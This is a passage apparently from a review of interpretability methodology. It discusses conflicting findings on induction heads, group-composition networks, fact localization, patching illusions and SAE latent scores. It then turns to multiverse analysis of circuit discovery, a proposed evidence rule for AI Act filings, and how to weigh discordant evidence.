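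Removing function vector heads did more damage than removing induction heads, especially in larger models. But removing induction heads did some damage too, and the two groups were hard to separate because function vector heads typically scored higher on induction than 90–95% of all heads, though few heads were in the top 2% for both. Yin and Steinhardt therefore removed induction heads while keeping the top function vector heads. In models with more than a billion parameters, this did about as little damage as removing heads at random. Removing function vector heads while keeping the top induction heads still did a lot of damage.

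On Olsson and colleagues' measure, by contrast, induction heads mattered more than function vector heads in models above 345 million parameters, although the gap narrowed as models grew. Much of the conflict therefore came from using "in-context learning" to mean two things. Olsson and colleagues had mentioned both meanings and said which one they measured. *How Depth Growth and Looping Shape In-Context Learning in Language Models* (2026) has since found the same split in three models with different designs. Induction heads help models predict later tokens, but they are a poor explanation of few-shot learning in large models.

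### How small networks combine permutations

The next dispute is about networks with one hidden layer that learn to combine two permutations, or reorderings, of five items. Five items have 120 permutations, which form 14,400 pairs, so researchers can test every possible input.

Chughtai, Chan and Nanda (2023), in *A Toy Model of Universality*, concluded that the network multiplies matrices. A representation $\rho$ assigns a matrix to each permutation so that multiplying two matrices gives the matrix of the combined permutation. On their account, the network computes $\rho(a)\rho(b) = \rho(ab)$ and gives each possible answer $c$ the score

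$$\mathrm{tr}\big(\rho(a)\,\rho(b)\,\rho(c^{-1})\big),$$

where $\mathrm{tr}$ is the sum of the diagonal entries. The score is highest when $c = ab$. Two representations accounted for 84.8% of the variance in the logits, and the same two accounted for almost all of the input and output weights. Chughtai and colleagues also reported finding the product $\rho(ab)$ in the hidden layer. Ablating the parts that their account treated as noise did no harm.

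Stander, Yu and colleagues (2023), in *Grokking Group Multiplication with Cosets*, reproduced the set-up and reached a different conclusion. They found that nearly every neuron sorts permutations into groups called cosets, such as all the permutations that move item 1 to place 5. Suppose the first permutation moves item 1 to place $k$, and the second moves whatever is in place $m$ to place 5. Together they move item 1 to place 5 exactly when $k = m$. A neuron can check this by computing

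$$\mathrm{ReLU}\big(v(k) - v(m)\big),$$

where $v$ takes the values 4, 2, 0, −2 and −4 for the five places. The difference is zero only when the places match. ReLU also turns negative differences into zero, so the network needs a second neuron with the signs reversed to catch the other mismatches. There are 25 combinations of item and place, and together these checks identify the answer.

Stander and colleagues tested this account by intervening on 128 networks. Reversing the sign of one permutation's contribution reduced accuracy to 0%, while reversing both signs left it at 100%. When they replaced ReLU with the absolute value, so that one neuron could detect every mismatch, the networks' loss fell. They argued that this would not be expected if the networks multiplied matrices, and that most of Chughtai and colleagues' evidence fits both accounts. They also could not find the matrix products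 in the hidden layer, except for the one-dimensional sign representation, which uses only 1 and −1.

Wu, Jaburi and colleagues (2024), in *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks*, found that both research teams had described real properties of the neurons. Each neuron draws on a single representation and is constant on cosets. They proved that any function with both properties has a more specific structure, in which the representation's matrices permute a finite set of vectors and the neuron projects those vectors onto a fixed direction. They also worked out how the neurons combine, with at least one neuron for every pair of vectors.

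This explained why networks learn one representation much more often than another with matrices of the same size, a difference that had puzzled Chughtai and colleagues. The common one needs a set of only 5 vectors, and so 25 neurons, while the rarer one needs 10 vectors and 100 neurons.

To test the new explanation, Wu and colleagues used it to prove how accurate a network must be:

1. Build an idealized network that follows the explanation exactly.
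2. Calculate how far its score for the right answer exceeds its best score for a wrong one.
3. Calculate a limit on how far the real network's scores can differ from the idealized ones.
4. Count the inputs for which the lead in step 2 is larger than the limit in step 3. The real network must be right on all of them.

A false explanation cannot produce a guarantee higher than the real accuracy. The calculation took 0.75 seconds on average, compared with 2.20 seconds for running the network on every pair, so the explanation saved computation. The calculation guaranteed at least 95% accuracy for 45 of 100 networks but gave no guarantee for about half. Many of the networks without a guarantee worked differently from the explanation. A similar proof based on cosets alone gave no guarantee for any network. Wu and colleagues don't treat this as strong evidence against the coset account, because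 their translation of it into a proof may have been too pessimistic.

They also repeated Stander and colleagues' interventions on a network that could not be using the coset method, and got results in the same direction. Stander and colleagues' results therefore support the coset account only weakly, although the interventions could have refuted it.

Lan, Oozeer and colleagues (2026) use this dispute as the opening example in *Make Mechanistic Interpretability Auditable*. They say that both sides were partly right but that their experimental methods made the results impossible to compare. This isn't quite accurate, because the networks and the task were the same and Stander and colleagues compared the evidence point by point. The main problem was that both explanations left part of the calculation unspecified, so much of the evidence fitted either one. Research on the task continues, and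 *Neural Networks Provably Learn Spectral Representations for Group Composition* (2026) studies mathematically what similar networks learn when trained on every pair.

### Locating a fact and editing it

In 2022 Meng and colleagues used causal tracing, a form of activation patching, to find where GPT models recall facts. In prompts such as "The Space Needle is in the city of", they added noise to the subject, "The Space Needle", then restored one internal state at a time to see which brought back "Seattle". Among the MLP blocks, those in the middle layers had the strongest effects. They then changed a fact by editing the weights of one such block, which seemed to confirm the location.

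Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023) tested this in *Does Localization Inform Editing?* If a fact is stored in the layers that tracing identifies, editing should work best in those layers. They compared tracing results with editing success, fact by fact and layer by layer, and found that tracing gave no useful guidance about which layer to edit. Edits often worked well in layers where tracing had found little.

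They also tried several other editing tasks, such as erasing a fact. Tracing helped predict success in only one of them, and even there the choice of layer was a far better predictor. In that task, the edit had to restore the right answer after noise was added to the subject, which is almost the same problem as in tracing. Tracing shows which states carry the information while the network runs, but editing weights in many different places may change the answer.

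Later work supports this distinction. Wang and Veitch, in *Does Editing Provide Evidence for Localization?* (2025), found that well-optimized edits in random places could be as effective as retraining the whole model, so a successful edit is weak evidence that the behaviour was located there. However, *Mechanistic Unlearning* (2024) found that edits to the components that look up a fact held up better when the question was reworded and were harder to undo by further training. Location seems to matter more when an edit has to do more than change one answer.

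### A patch that opens an unused pathway

Makelov, Lange and colleagues (2023) offered an explanation for Hase and colleagues' result in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking For?* They showed that patching a direction can change the output as predicted even though the network doesn't normally use it. Lamsiyah and colleagues describe the direction as having one part that tracks the concept but has no effect on the output, and another that can affect the output but is normally dormant.

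A network with three hidden units is enough to show how this works. For an input $x$, let the units and the output be

$$h = (x,\ 0,\ x), \qquad y = 2h_2 + h_3.$$

The network outputs $y = x$, and this output comes entirely from the third unit. When $x = 1$, $h = (1, 0, 1)$, and when $x = 5$, $h = (5, 0, 5)$. If we patch from the second run into the first, but only along the direction that combines the first two units equally, $h$ becomes $(3, 2, 1)$ and the output is $2 \times 2 + 1 = 5$.

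The patch worked perfectly, but it did so by turning on a unit that is zero for every ordinary input. Patching the third unit would also have given 5, so we can't tell from the output alone which patch found the real mechanism. But the first unit never affects the output, and if we remove it from the patched direction, only the second unit is left. Patching the second unit alone changes nothing, because it is zero in both runs.

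Makelov and colleagues found similar cases in factual recall and in the indirect object task. They also gave an example where patching a direction agreed with the known circuit, and they did not conclude that the method is always misleading. Wu, Geiger and colleagues replied in 2024 that the definition of an illusion was too broad, because some intuitive and desirable explanations would also meet it. They attributed the examples in real networks to the way Makelov and colleagues had trained and evaluated the directions.

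The toy example shows that the problem can occur, so the remaining disagreement is about how often it does. In the DAS experiments described earlier, Liu and Chen found little sign of it in ordinary small models.

### Scores based on activity and scores based on effects

Researchers often choose SAE latents by how closely their activity tracks a behaviour, then ablate or amplify them to change that behaviour. Guo, Li and Chen (2026), in *What Do Sparse Autoencoder Feature Discovery Scores Identify?*, tested whether a latent's activity predicts the effect of intervening on it. When Gemma-2-9B completed "In Turkey, people commonly speak", it gave "Turkish" a probability of 0.349. Ablating the latent ranked first by an activity-based score barely changed this probability, while ablating the one ranked 23rd raised it to 0.403. They picked this example after seeing the overall results.

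A linear probe and an intervention can give different results for the same activation. Suppose that two activations are always equal on ordinary prompts and only the second affects the output. A linear probe on the first will predict the output perfectly, but changing the first will do nothing. We can't tell from ordinary prompts alone which activation affects the output, because the two are equal on all of them.

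Guo and colleagues compared probes with attribution patching, which uses gradients to estimate an intervention's effect. Across four models and their SAEs, this estimate was typically about 3–5% as large as the probe's coefficient. The effects of small interventions on the models closely matched the gradient estimate.

When ablating a single latent had some effect, the gradient predicted the direction correctly in 91–97% of cases and the probe in 17–35%. The probe could score worse than guessing because a prediction of no change counted as a failure. It read only the last token, so it predicted no change whenever a latent was active only on earlier ones.

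The gradient estimate also has a built-in advantage because it approximates the intervention itself, though it became unreliable for large changes, at about five times a latent's maximum observed activation. Still, the comparison shows that choosing latents by activity can select different latents than choosing by gradient. In 28 groups of candidate latents, the gradient identified the one with the largest measured effect 16 times, compared with 3 times for the activity-based score and once for the probe. Neither kind of score shows that a latent is the mechanism behind a behaviour.

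### Three good results that failed their controls

Eftekharizadeh (2026), in *What Would Falsify It?*, gave language models multiple-choice questions with a misleading hint stating that an expert had chosen a particular wrong option. In three models, the hint raised the rate of choosing that option by 64 to 68 percentage points. When asked to explain their answers, the models rarely mentioned the hint. Eftekharizadeh asked whether it still influenced the computation that produced the explanation.

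Eftekharizadeh used three kinds of method, and each gave a result that looked positive. An analyst who only counted agreeing methods would have taken all three as support.

| Method | Positive result | Control | Result of the control |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ranking components by their effect | The top components had 2.4 times the effect of random ones | A second set of questions, with a required ratio of 2.0 | The ratio was 1.85, and the effect was too small relative to the noise |
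| Patching activations from the answer into the explanation | The output moved by 0.194 | Activations from a run with a different hint | The output moved by 0.189 |
| Finding a direction for the hint and removing it | The direction predicted the hint well ($R^2 = 0.95$), and removing it had an effect | A direction fitted in the same way to scrambled labels | It reproduced 61–76% of the effect |

The last row comes from Llama-3.2-3B, which showed the largest effect of this kind, only about 0.3% of the effect of changing the hint itself. A random direction with similar geometry had a smaller effect, so an analyst who used only that control would have accepted the finding. Scrambling the labels was a harder test because it kept the fitting procedure but removed the information about the hint.

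A fourth model, Llama-3.2-1B, passed the main test on one of two interventions. But the edits along the hint direction were about 3 times as large as one control's edits and about 12 times as large as the other's, which could explain the difference. Eftekharizadeh reported the pass along with this problem and did not change the rule afterwards.

Despite the failed controls, the hint might still affect the explanations through a route that none of the methods tested. The experiment also changed both the option that the hint named and whether the hint agreed with the answer the model had to explain, so even a clear pass would not have shown which change mattered.

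### Neurons or SAE latents

Researchers also disagree about which units to use to describe a mechanism. In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (October 2026), Nick Cammarata of the interpretability company Goodfire argues that single neurons are much less mixed than people usually assume when they argue for SAEs. Cammarata estimates that about 90% of the neurons in one open language model have a single main job, if a neuron's positive and negative activations count separately. Anthropic's *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (November 2026) reports that a neuron rarely contributes two unrelated concepts at the same time.

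Both findings favour neurons, but they are different claims. A neuron might respond to legal terms in one text and bird names in another, so it would have two roles even though it never served both at once. Counting positive and negative activations separately also makes neurons look more specialised, because a neuron with one role in each direction counts as two units with one role each.

Unlike SAE features, a trained network's neurons don't depend on the random seed used to train a dictionary. This avoids one problem with SAEs, but it also means that finding the same neuron in every analysis is not evidence that it is a meaningful unit.

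A fair test would describe neurons and latents from the same texts, then use the descriptions to predict the effect of ablating each unit on new texts. It would also need two controls: a network with random weights, as in Heap and colleagues' study, and a set of directions made by mixing the neurons at random. If the mixed directions did as well as the neurons, the result would not favour neurons as units.

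## Running all defensible analyses: multiverse and specification-curve analysis

Most of the robustness tests described so far change one choice and hold the others fixed. They can miss cases where two choices matter only in combination, such as when two kinds of ablation agree under one metric but disagree under another. A multiverse analysis runs every defensible combination of choices and reports how the conclusion varies. Psychologists and statisticians developed the method after learning that a single analysis can be badly misleading.

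### Undisclosed flexibility in psychology

*False-Positive Psychology* (Simmons, Nelson and Simonsohn, 2011) describes an experiment in which 20 students listened to either the Beatles' "When I'm Sixty-Four" or an instrumental piece. After adjustment for their fathers' ages, the students who heard the Beatles had an average age of 20.1 years, compared with 21.5 for the others (p = 0.040). The data were real and the statistical test was legitimate, but listening to a song can't make people younger. The result came from what Simmons and colleagues call researcher degrees of freedom, the many decisions that researchers make while collecting and analysing data and often don't report.

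They also simulated experiments with no real effect. A single planned test gives a false positive 5% of the time. The table shows how often at least one analysis was significant when the researcher had some freedom to choose.

| What the researcher could choose | False positives |
|---|---|
| Either of two outcome measures, or their average | 9.5% |
| Whether to add 10 people per group if the first test failed | 7.7% |
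| Whether and how to adjust for gender | 11.7% |
| Which of three experimental conditions to report | 12.6% |
| All four | 60.7% |

None of this requires dishonesty. Simmons and colleagues blamed uncertainty about the right choice, combined with the wish for a significant result. Their main remedy was disclosure, but they also wanted reviewers to make authors show that their results did not depend on arbitrary decisions.

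### One study analysed 120 ways

Steegen et al. (2016) proposed multiverse analysis as a systematic way to run all defensible analyses. They tried it on a published claim that fertility affects women's religious and political attitudes differently depending on whether they are single. In the first of two studies, with 275 women, the p-value for religiosity was 0.012.

To get that result, the original researchers had to decide, among other things, which days of the cycle count as fertile and who counts as single. Steegen et al. found five ways to classify the days, two ways to estimate when the next cycle would begin, three ways to define "single", three rules for irregular cycles and two for women who were unsure of their dates. Where possible, they took the options from the original researchers' earlier papers, so those researchers would have little reason to call them unreasonable. This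 gave $5 \times 2 \times 3 \times 3 \times 2 = 180$ combinations, or 120 after they removed the inconsistent ones.

Only seven of the 120 analyses were significant. In the second study, which had 502 women and 210 possible analyses, the share of significant results ranged from 8% for economic attitudes to 57% for campaign donations.

Sorting the results by choice showed one reason they differed. The result for social attitudes was significant when women who chose the questionnaire answer "dating or involved with only one partner" counted as single, but not when they counted as being in a relationship. A clearer question would have removed that choice and cut the 120 analyses to 40. Steegen et al. call this deflating the multiverse, and they recommend doing it through better measurement and more precise theory. Preregistration, in which researchers publish their plan before starting, doesn't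 help here because it commits them to one combination of choices without revealing what the others would have shown.

### The procedure and the specification curve

Simonsohn, Simmons and Nelson developed a closely related method in *Specification Curve* (2015; final version 2020). It adds a standard graph and a joint test of all the results. For a claim about a network, the combined procedure has six steps.

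1. State the question and list the choices involved in answering it. Saraceno and Calcagnì (2026), in *Towards a Geometric Characterization of Multiverse Analysis*, require every specification to address the same quantity, or at least comparable ones, because otherwise the results may differ only because the questions do.
2. List the defensible options for each choice, and cite a source for each option.
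3. Remove combinations that make no sense or duplicate one another, such as zero ablation paired with each kind of corrupted prompt, which it does not use.
4. Run all the remaining combinations, or a random sample if there are too many. Record the ones that fail. Linde, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Making Uncertainty Visible*, point out that published reports usually omit failures, even though complex computational methods fail often.
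5. Put the results in order from smallest to largest and plot them, marking underneath which options produced each one. This plot is the specification curve.
6. Test the whole set of results against a null hypothesis, if there is a valid way to do so.

Simonsohn and colleagues' best-known example concerns a claim that hurricanes with feminine names kill more people. They ran 1,728 specifications and found that the result depended on choices such as whether to remove outliers. To test a whole specification curve like this one, an analyst could shuffle the names among the hurricanes, rerun every specification, and repeat many times to see how often the shuffled data produce an equally strong set of results. Counting significant results would not be a valid test, because all the specifications use the same hurricanes and tend to be wrong together. The shuffled curves have roughly the same dependence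 between specifications.

For a network, the equivalent would be to repeat the grid on many copies with randomized weights, or to compare the circuits with random ones of the same size. Repeating a grid of thousands of runs would take a great deal of compute. Rohrer, Hullman and Gelman, in *What's a multiverse good for anyway?*, also mention doubts about whether the null hypothesis behind a single p-value for a whole curve is sensible, and whether it matches what researchers go on to conclude.

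### Flip rate and modal share

Conclusions in interpretability are often statements, such as "the mechanism is in the late layers", and statements can't be plotted in order of size. Two simpler measures work for them. Suppose $N$ specifications produce a conclusion, and $n_c$ of them produce conclusion $c$. The flip rate $F$ is the probability that two different specifications drawn at random lead to different conclusions, and the modal share $\pi^*$ is the fraction that give the commonest one:

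$$F = 1 - \sum_c \frac{n_c(n_c - 1)}{N(N-1)}, \qquad \pi^* = \max_c \frac{n_c}{N}.$$

For example, suppose ten specifications give conclusion A six times, B three times and C once. They form 45 pairs, of which 15 agree on A and 3 agree on B. The other 27 disagree, so the flip rate is $27/45 = 0.6$. The modal share is $6/10$, also 0.6, but the two measures usually differ. If the last specification had given B instead of C, the modal share would still be 0.6 and the flip rate would be $24/45 = 0.53$.

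Both measures depend on what the analyst puts in the grid. Suppose the specification that gave C used zero ablation, and the analyst reruns it with five more seeds and gets C every time. The counts become six, three and six, so the modal share falls to 0.4 and the flip rate rises to 0.69, even though the network is the same and the analyst has learned nothing new about how A and B compare.

### A first use in machine learning

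Bell, Kampman and colleagues introduced multiverse analysis to machine learning in *Modeling the Machine Learning Multiverse* (2022). Some machine learning settings, such as the learning rate (the size of each training step), vary continuously, so nobody can run every combination. Bell and colleagues fitted a statistical model, a Gaussian process, to the results they had and used it to predict the rest. They also used it to choose the next runs, picking those that would most reduce uncertainty across the whole space of settings, whereas ordinary tuning looks for the settings that perform best.

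Their first case was a dispute over whether plain gradient descent with momentum trains an image classifier better than Adam, a popular method that adapts its step sizes. They varied the learning rate and epsilon, a small constant in Adam. Gradient descent performed better over a wide middle range of learning rates and Adam performed better outside it, though the evidence was weaker at the high end. The learning rate accounted for about 99% of the variation in the gap between the two methods, and epsilon for almost none. Two research groups could therefore have reached opposite conclusions by using different learning rates.

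In the second case, Bell and colleagues tested whether training on larger batches of examples makes a network less accurate on new data. Accuracy held up on two of the three image datasets as long as the learning rate rose with the batch size. But they left 124 of the 224 runs out of the main analysis because those runs either failed to converge or did not fit the training data well enough.

They trained a new network for every specification, so their results are about training. An interpretability multiverse keeps the network fixed, but it could use the same kind of statistical model for continuous choices such as a circuit's threshold.

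### Mahale's grid for indirect object identification

Published code offers 18,480 ways to search GPT-2 small for the indirect object circuit, by Mahale's count. One of the seven search objectives turned out not to run on this task at all. The other six leave

$$6 \times 22 \times 4 \times 3 \times 2 \times 5 = 15{,}840$$

specifications. Mahale preregistered this grid and ran all of it, and published the results in August 2026.

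Mahale's motivation was the EU's AI Act, which requires companies that provide high-risk AI systems to file technical documentation on how those systems reach their decisions. A circuit is an obvious kind of evidence to include. Mahale wanted to know whether two competent analysts who studied the same system with the same software, but chose different defensible settings, would file the same statement. A fixed program turned each circuit into a structured statement that included the circuit's location in the network and its size. The program always gave identical circuits identical statements, which a language model might not have done.

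Of the 15,840 specifications, 7,561 produced a statement. The flip rate was 0.73 (95% confidence interval 0.725 to 0.738), so two analysts choosing at random would disagree almost three times in four. The modal share was 0.41. The two most common statements conflicted, with one locating the mechanism in the early layers and the other in the late layers. Each may be partly true, since Wang and colleagues' circuit works in several stages.

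Agreeing on a standard for one choice would help, but not much. Fixing the output metric, the most influential choice, reduced the flip rate only to 0.59.

### The effect of circuit size

The threshold rule determined circuit size, which was not one of the seven choices and ranged from 10 to 10,000 edges. The table gives the flip rate for circuits of each size and for random circuits with the same number of edges.

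| Edges | Circuits found | Flip rate, found | Flip rate, random |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2,492 | 0.45 | 0.73 |
| 20 | 489 | 0.34 | 0.66 |
| 50 | 519 | 0.46 | 0.73 |
| 100 | 242 | 0.58 | 0.66 |
| 200 | 199 | 0.51 | 0.64 |
| 500 | 236 | 0.43 | 0.14 |
| 1,000 | 380 | 0.51 | 0 |
| 2,000 | 312 | 0.57 | 0 |
| 5,000 | 625 | 0 | 0 |
| 10,000 | 2,067 | 0 | 0 |

The counts imply that only about 21% of pairs consist of two circuits of the same size. Pairs of different sizes disagreed about 85% of the time, though some of those disagreements are trivial because the statement mentions size. When Mahale compared only circuits of equal size and dropped size from the statement, the flip rate fell from 0.73 to 0.27 (0.255 to 0.286), which still exceeded the limit Mahale had set in advance.

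The lower figure is also flawed, because it includes 2,692 circuits with 5,000 edges or more. Each of these got the same statement as the others of its size, probably because a circuit that large includes much of the network wherever the search begins. They therefore pull down the average rate of disagreement. Without them, two circuits of the same size get different statements about 45% of the time. That seems the fairest single figure for circuits small enough to be informative.

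Size also distorts the comparison with random circuits. Up to 200 edges, the circuits found by the searches led to more consistent statements than random circuits did, as expected if the searches respond to something in the network. From 500 to 2,000 edges, the random circuits led to more consistent statements. Large random circuits spread their edges over the whole network, and the statement is too coarse to distinguish them, so they all get the same one. Combining all the sizes therefore makes random circuits look more stable overall, which a reader could mistake for evidence that circuit discovery is worse than chance.

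### Whether the different circuits do the same thing

Makou and colleagues' results suggest a possible defence of circuit discovery, which is that conflicting statements might matter less than they seem to if different searches pick out different edges of one mechanism. Mahale tested this by checking whether the circuits got the same sentences right. On average, two circuits agreed on 60% of sentences, but Cohen's kappa was only 0.015, so nearly all of that agreement would be expected by chance given their accuracies. Kappa did not exceed 0.05 at any size. The median Jaccard overlap between circuits was 4%.

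This is good evidence that the circuits are not interchangeable, but weaker evidence that they share no mechanism. At the low end, average accuracy was about 51%, and guessing between two names would score 50%. When circuits barely do the task, the sentences they each get right will be unrelated whatever the network does. At the high end, accuracy was about 95%, so kappa depends heavily on whether a few errors coincide. Two circuits could share the main mechanism and still fail on different sentences because of their other edges.

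The 4% overlap is also hard to interpret because most pairs of circuits differ in size, which lowers Jaccard overlap even when one lies inside the other.

Mahale had also predicted that the statements would differ more than the circuits' behaviour, and overall they did. Statements conflicted for 73% of pairs, while the circuits' verdicts differed on 40% of sentences. This gap of 33 percentage points was well above the 10-point minimum Mahale had set. But when Mahale compared circuits of the same size, the gap fell below that minimum at six of the ten sizes, and at five of those six the behaviour differed more than the statements did. Mahale reports the overall result because it was preregistered, and includes the breakdown by size because the overall result alone would mislead.

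### Options that are not equally good

A multiverse analysis treats every option as equally reasonable. Del Giudice and Gangestad (2021) argue in *A Traveler's Guide to the Multiverse* that this is often false and that the error grows quickly as choices and options are added. If an analysis involves five choices with two options each, and one option is better every time, only one of the 32 combinations (about 3%) is fully justified. With three options each, the share falls to 0.4%.

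A simulation of 300 people showed the danger of looking only at the overall distribution of results. In the simulated data, inflammation increased depression with a true effect of 0.20. Combining 19 ways to measure inflammation, 16 sets of control variables and four rules for outliers produced 1,216 specifications. The median estimate was 0.01, and only 27% of the results were significant, so someone who saw only the distribution would have concluded that inflammation had no effect. Many of the specifications adjusted for fatigue, which in the simulation was a result of both inflammation and depression. Adjusting for a shared result of two things distorts the estimated relationship between them.

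Del Giudice and Gangestad recommend sorting choices into three types before running anything:

- Type E, for equivalent. The options should give the same answer apart from chance, and belong in one multiverse.
- Type N, for non-equivalent. One option is better, or the options address different questions. The analyst should drop the worse option or analyse each question separately.
- Type U, for uncertain. The analyst doesn't know whether the options are equivalent, or doesn't know which is better. The analyst should explore them in separate multiverses.

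For the inflammation data, this reduced 1,216 specifications to two sets of six. The two sets reflected real uncertainty about the role of fatigue.

In circuit discovery, the prompt seed is clearly a Type E choice. The type of ablation is often Type N, because zero ablation and mean ablation can test different questions. Using a fast approximation is also Type N if exact patching is feasible. The output metric is probably Type U, because there are good reasons to expect different metrics to pick out different heads, but no agreement on which metric to use. Type U choices may be the most common. Short et al. (2026) say in *Multicurious* that researchers' choices are often defensible but rarely have a strong theoretical basis.

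Mahale's grid mixes all three types, so 0.73 overstates how uncertain we should be about any one well-defined question. That figure may still be a fair answer to Mahale's own question. Rohrer and colleagues distinguish between using a multiverse to criticise a practice and using it to find out what is true. For criticism, they think it is reasonable to include analyses that address different questions if researchers might plausibly have run them. Every option in Mahale's grid came from published code, and a company preparing a filing could have chosen any of them.

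Classifying options into types also leaves the analyst some freedom. Rohrer and colleagues worry that, without preregistration, researchers could decide which options are equivalent based on which results suit them. In one dispute about teenagers' digital technology use and well-being, two groups ran specification curves on the same data. One concluded that any association was small, and the other found a substantial negative association between social media use and well-being among girls.

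### Failed specifications and missing options

More than half of Mahale's specifications (52.3%) produced no statement. Some metrics failed more often than others, so the remaining circuits over-represent the metrics that failed less often. Mahale set the rule for discarding specifications in advance and did not repair any that failed, which rules out selective repair but leaves the imbalance in place. The share of the most common statement also depends on whether failures are counted. It came from 41% of the specifications that produced a statement, but only about 20% of all specifications.

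The grid covers only the options in one software library, so it leaves out Li and Janson's optimal ablation. Adding specifications can't reduce the number of different statements the grid produces, but it could lower the flip rate if most of them gave the most common statement. The flip rate therefore isn't necessarily a lower bound for the field's full set of defensible choices, although Mahale describes it as one.

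### Reading the spread or reading the choices

Researchers also disagree about how to interpret a finished multiverse. Linde, Sun and Chan (2026), in *IPMAN*, distinguish an estimate-centric position, in which the spread of results is itself the finding, from a specification-centric position, under which a result is meaningful only together with the choices that produced it. They favor the specification-centric position and cite a review which found that about a quarter of published multiverse analyses are estimate-centric.

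In a study covering 3.6 billion specifications, Ganslmeier and Vlandas concluded that results in political science are fragile. The sociologist Katrin Auspurg replied that many of the specifications were unjustified, some because they violated the assumptions of the statistical models. The estimates became more stable once she removed most of them. In their response, Ganslmeier and Vlandas put more weight on finding out which choices matter.

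If 41% of specifications give one statement, that does not mean the statement has a 41% chance of being right. Rohrer and colleagues explain that the specifications may not be equally likely to be correct, and that they depend on one another. The ten-specification example shows how easily extra seeds can change the percentages. The alternative is to treat every conclusion that appears at all as possible, which is logically safer but leaves little to report when the grid is large.

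The choice of graph can affect how readers interpret the results. A density plot shows how common each result is but not the choices behind it. A specification curve shows both, but becomes unreadable when there are many specifications, and Simonsohn and colleagues plotted only a selection of their 1,728. Linde, Sun and Chan propose drawing a decision tree instead and pruning it until only the most important choices remain. A tree can also show which choices matter in combination.

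*CIRCUS* (2026) applies the same idea to single edges. It counts how often each edge appears across a set of configurations, then sorts the edges into core, contingent and noise. The paper describes this count only as a frequency within the chosen set of configurations. The method was tested only on models with one to two billion parameters and on short factual prompts.

Mahale's results support both readings. The flip rate of 0.73 describes the spread, and its drop to 0.59 with a fixed metric and to 0.27 with a fixed size shows where some of the spread comes from. Knowing the sources is more useful to a researcher, who can choose a metric they can justify and report circuits at several sizes. The spread itself is more relevant to a regulator, who receives one statement and has to judge whether another analyst would have made the same one.

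### A proposed rule for filing evidence

Mahale proposes a rule for deciding when an interpretability claim is fit to file under the AI Act:

1. List the choices and their defensible options, with a citation for each option.
2. Publish the program that turns a circuit into a statement. It must always give the same output for the same circuit, and it must not be a language model.
3. Run the specifications and compute the modal share and flip rate.
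4. Choose a tolerance $\alpha$, and file the statement only if $\pi^* \geq 1 - \alpha$.
5. Report both figures, the failure rate for each option, and a breakdown of any statistic that combines different groups.

With a tolerance of 5%, at least 95% of the specifications would have to give the same statement. The indirect object claim reached 41%, so it would pass only with a tolerance of 59% or more. An advantage of the rule is that the regulator need not decide which metric or ablation is correct. Mahale also argues that calculating these figures takes little computation compared with running the searches.

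The evidence behind the rule comes from one small model and one task. Mahale expects model size to matter, since a larger model leaves more room for statements about layers and sizes to differ, but doesn't know in which direction. Mahale preregistered a replication on Pythia 160M, with three seeds instead of five, and defined what would count as success or failure. When the paper appeared, Mahale had not yet run the replication or a second task that was already designed.

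A company could also satisfy the rule without learning anything about its system. In the ten-specification example, adding 30 specifications that all give A would raise the modal share from 0.6 to 0.9. The requirement to cite every option makes this harder but does not prevent it, because adding another seed requires no citation. Mahale's data contain a more serious case, in which an analyst who considered only circuits with 10,000 edges would get a modal share of 1 and could file the statement at any tolerance. Random circuits of that size also have a modal share of 1, so the statement would be no evidence of what the network had learned. The rule would be much stronger if it also required the modal share of random circuits of the same size and rejected any claim whose modal share was no higher.

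## What to conclude when results conflict

A multiverse analysis can show that defensible analyses of one network lead to different conclusions, but not which conclusion to believe. Stegenga (2009), in *Robustness, Discordance, and Relevance*, argued that scientists usually face this kind of conflict and that robustness reasoning can't resolve it.

### Stegenga's objection and the replies

Stegenga accepts that agreement between independent methods is good evidence, and that Perrin's case for molecules was convincing. But he thinks philosophers overrate such cases because they mostly study scientific successes. Different kinds of evidence more often conflict, which he calls discordance. Results are inconsistent if one method supports a claim and another supports its denial. They are incongruent if telling whether they agree requires further assumptions, as when one method produces a list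 of attention heads and another produces a direction in an SAE's dictionary.

Stegenga's example is influenza. Clinicians believed it spread only by close contact, because outbreaks did not scatter over long distances and nurses rarely caught it from patients they had not cared for closely. Some virologists thought it could also travel through the air, and cited mathematical models, animal experiments and an outbreak on a grounded airliner. The answer determined whether hospitals needed cheap surgical masks or expensive fitted ones. British officials appealed to the "balance of evidence" without explaining how they had weighed it. Stegenga calls robustness "worse than useless" in such cases, because the variety of evidence causes the problem.

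Kuorikoski and Marchionni reply that a negative result can lower the probability of a claim in the same way that a positive one raises it, provided we know roughly how reliable each method is. Take the attention head from earlier, with a prior probability of 0.2 and methods that have a hit rate of 0.8 and a false-positive rate of 0.3. One positive and one negative result from independent methods multiply the odds by

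$$\frac{0.8}{0.3} \times \frac{0.2}{0.7} \approx 0.76,$$

which lowers the probability to 0.16. If we have no way to compare the methods' reliability, Kuorikoski and Marchionni advise suspending judgement. This concedes a good deal to Stegenga, because reliability is often unknown. Interpretability researchers are better placed than epidemiologists, though, as they can measure error rates on networks built to have a known circuit.

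*Robust and Discordant Evidence* (Hey, 2015) draws on clinical research to defend robustness as an aim of inquiry. If agreement is the aim, conflicting results mean the work is unfinished, and researchers should look for the cause of the conflict.

### The Hubble constant

Astronomers have been doing this for years with the Hubble constant, which measures how fast the universe is expanding. A value of 70 means a galaxy one megaparsec (about 3.3 million light years) farther away recedes 70 kilometres per second faster. Astronomers can calculate the value from radiation left over from the early universe, assuming the standard cosmological model, or they can build a "distance ladder". For the ladder, they use geometry to find the distances to nearby stars of a known type, then use those stars to find the distances to galaxies with supernovae. Supernovae are bright enough to measure the expansion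 much farther out.

By 2019, measurements of the early universe put the Hubble constant, the universe's current expansion rate, at 67.4 km/s/Mpc, while a distance ladder built on pulsating stars called Cepheids gave 74.0. Three newer methods then gave 73.3, 73.3 and 73.9. Many cosmologists concluded that such different methods could not share an error, and that the standard model of cosmology was in crisis.

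*A Crack in the Track of the Hubble Constant* (Gueguen, 2022) considers this premature, because a conflict threatens the theory only if it is residual, meaning that it remains after a thorough search for errors. One of the newer methods used light bent around massive galaxies, and its result depended on an assumption about how mass is distributed inside them. When researchers relaxed the assumption and added more galaxies, the value fell from 73.3 to 67.4, with a much larger uncertainty. The method's earlier agreement with Cepheids had not revealed this dependence.

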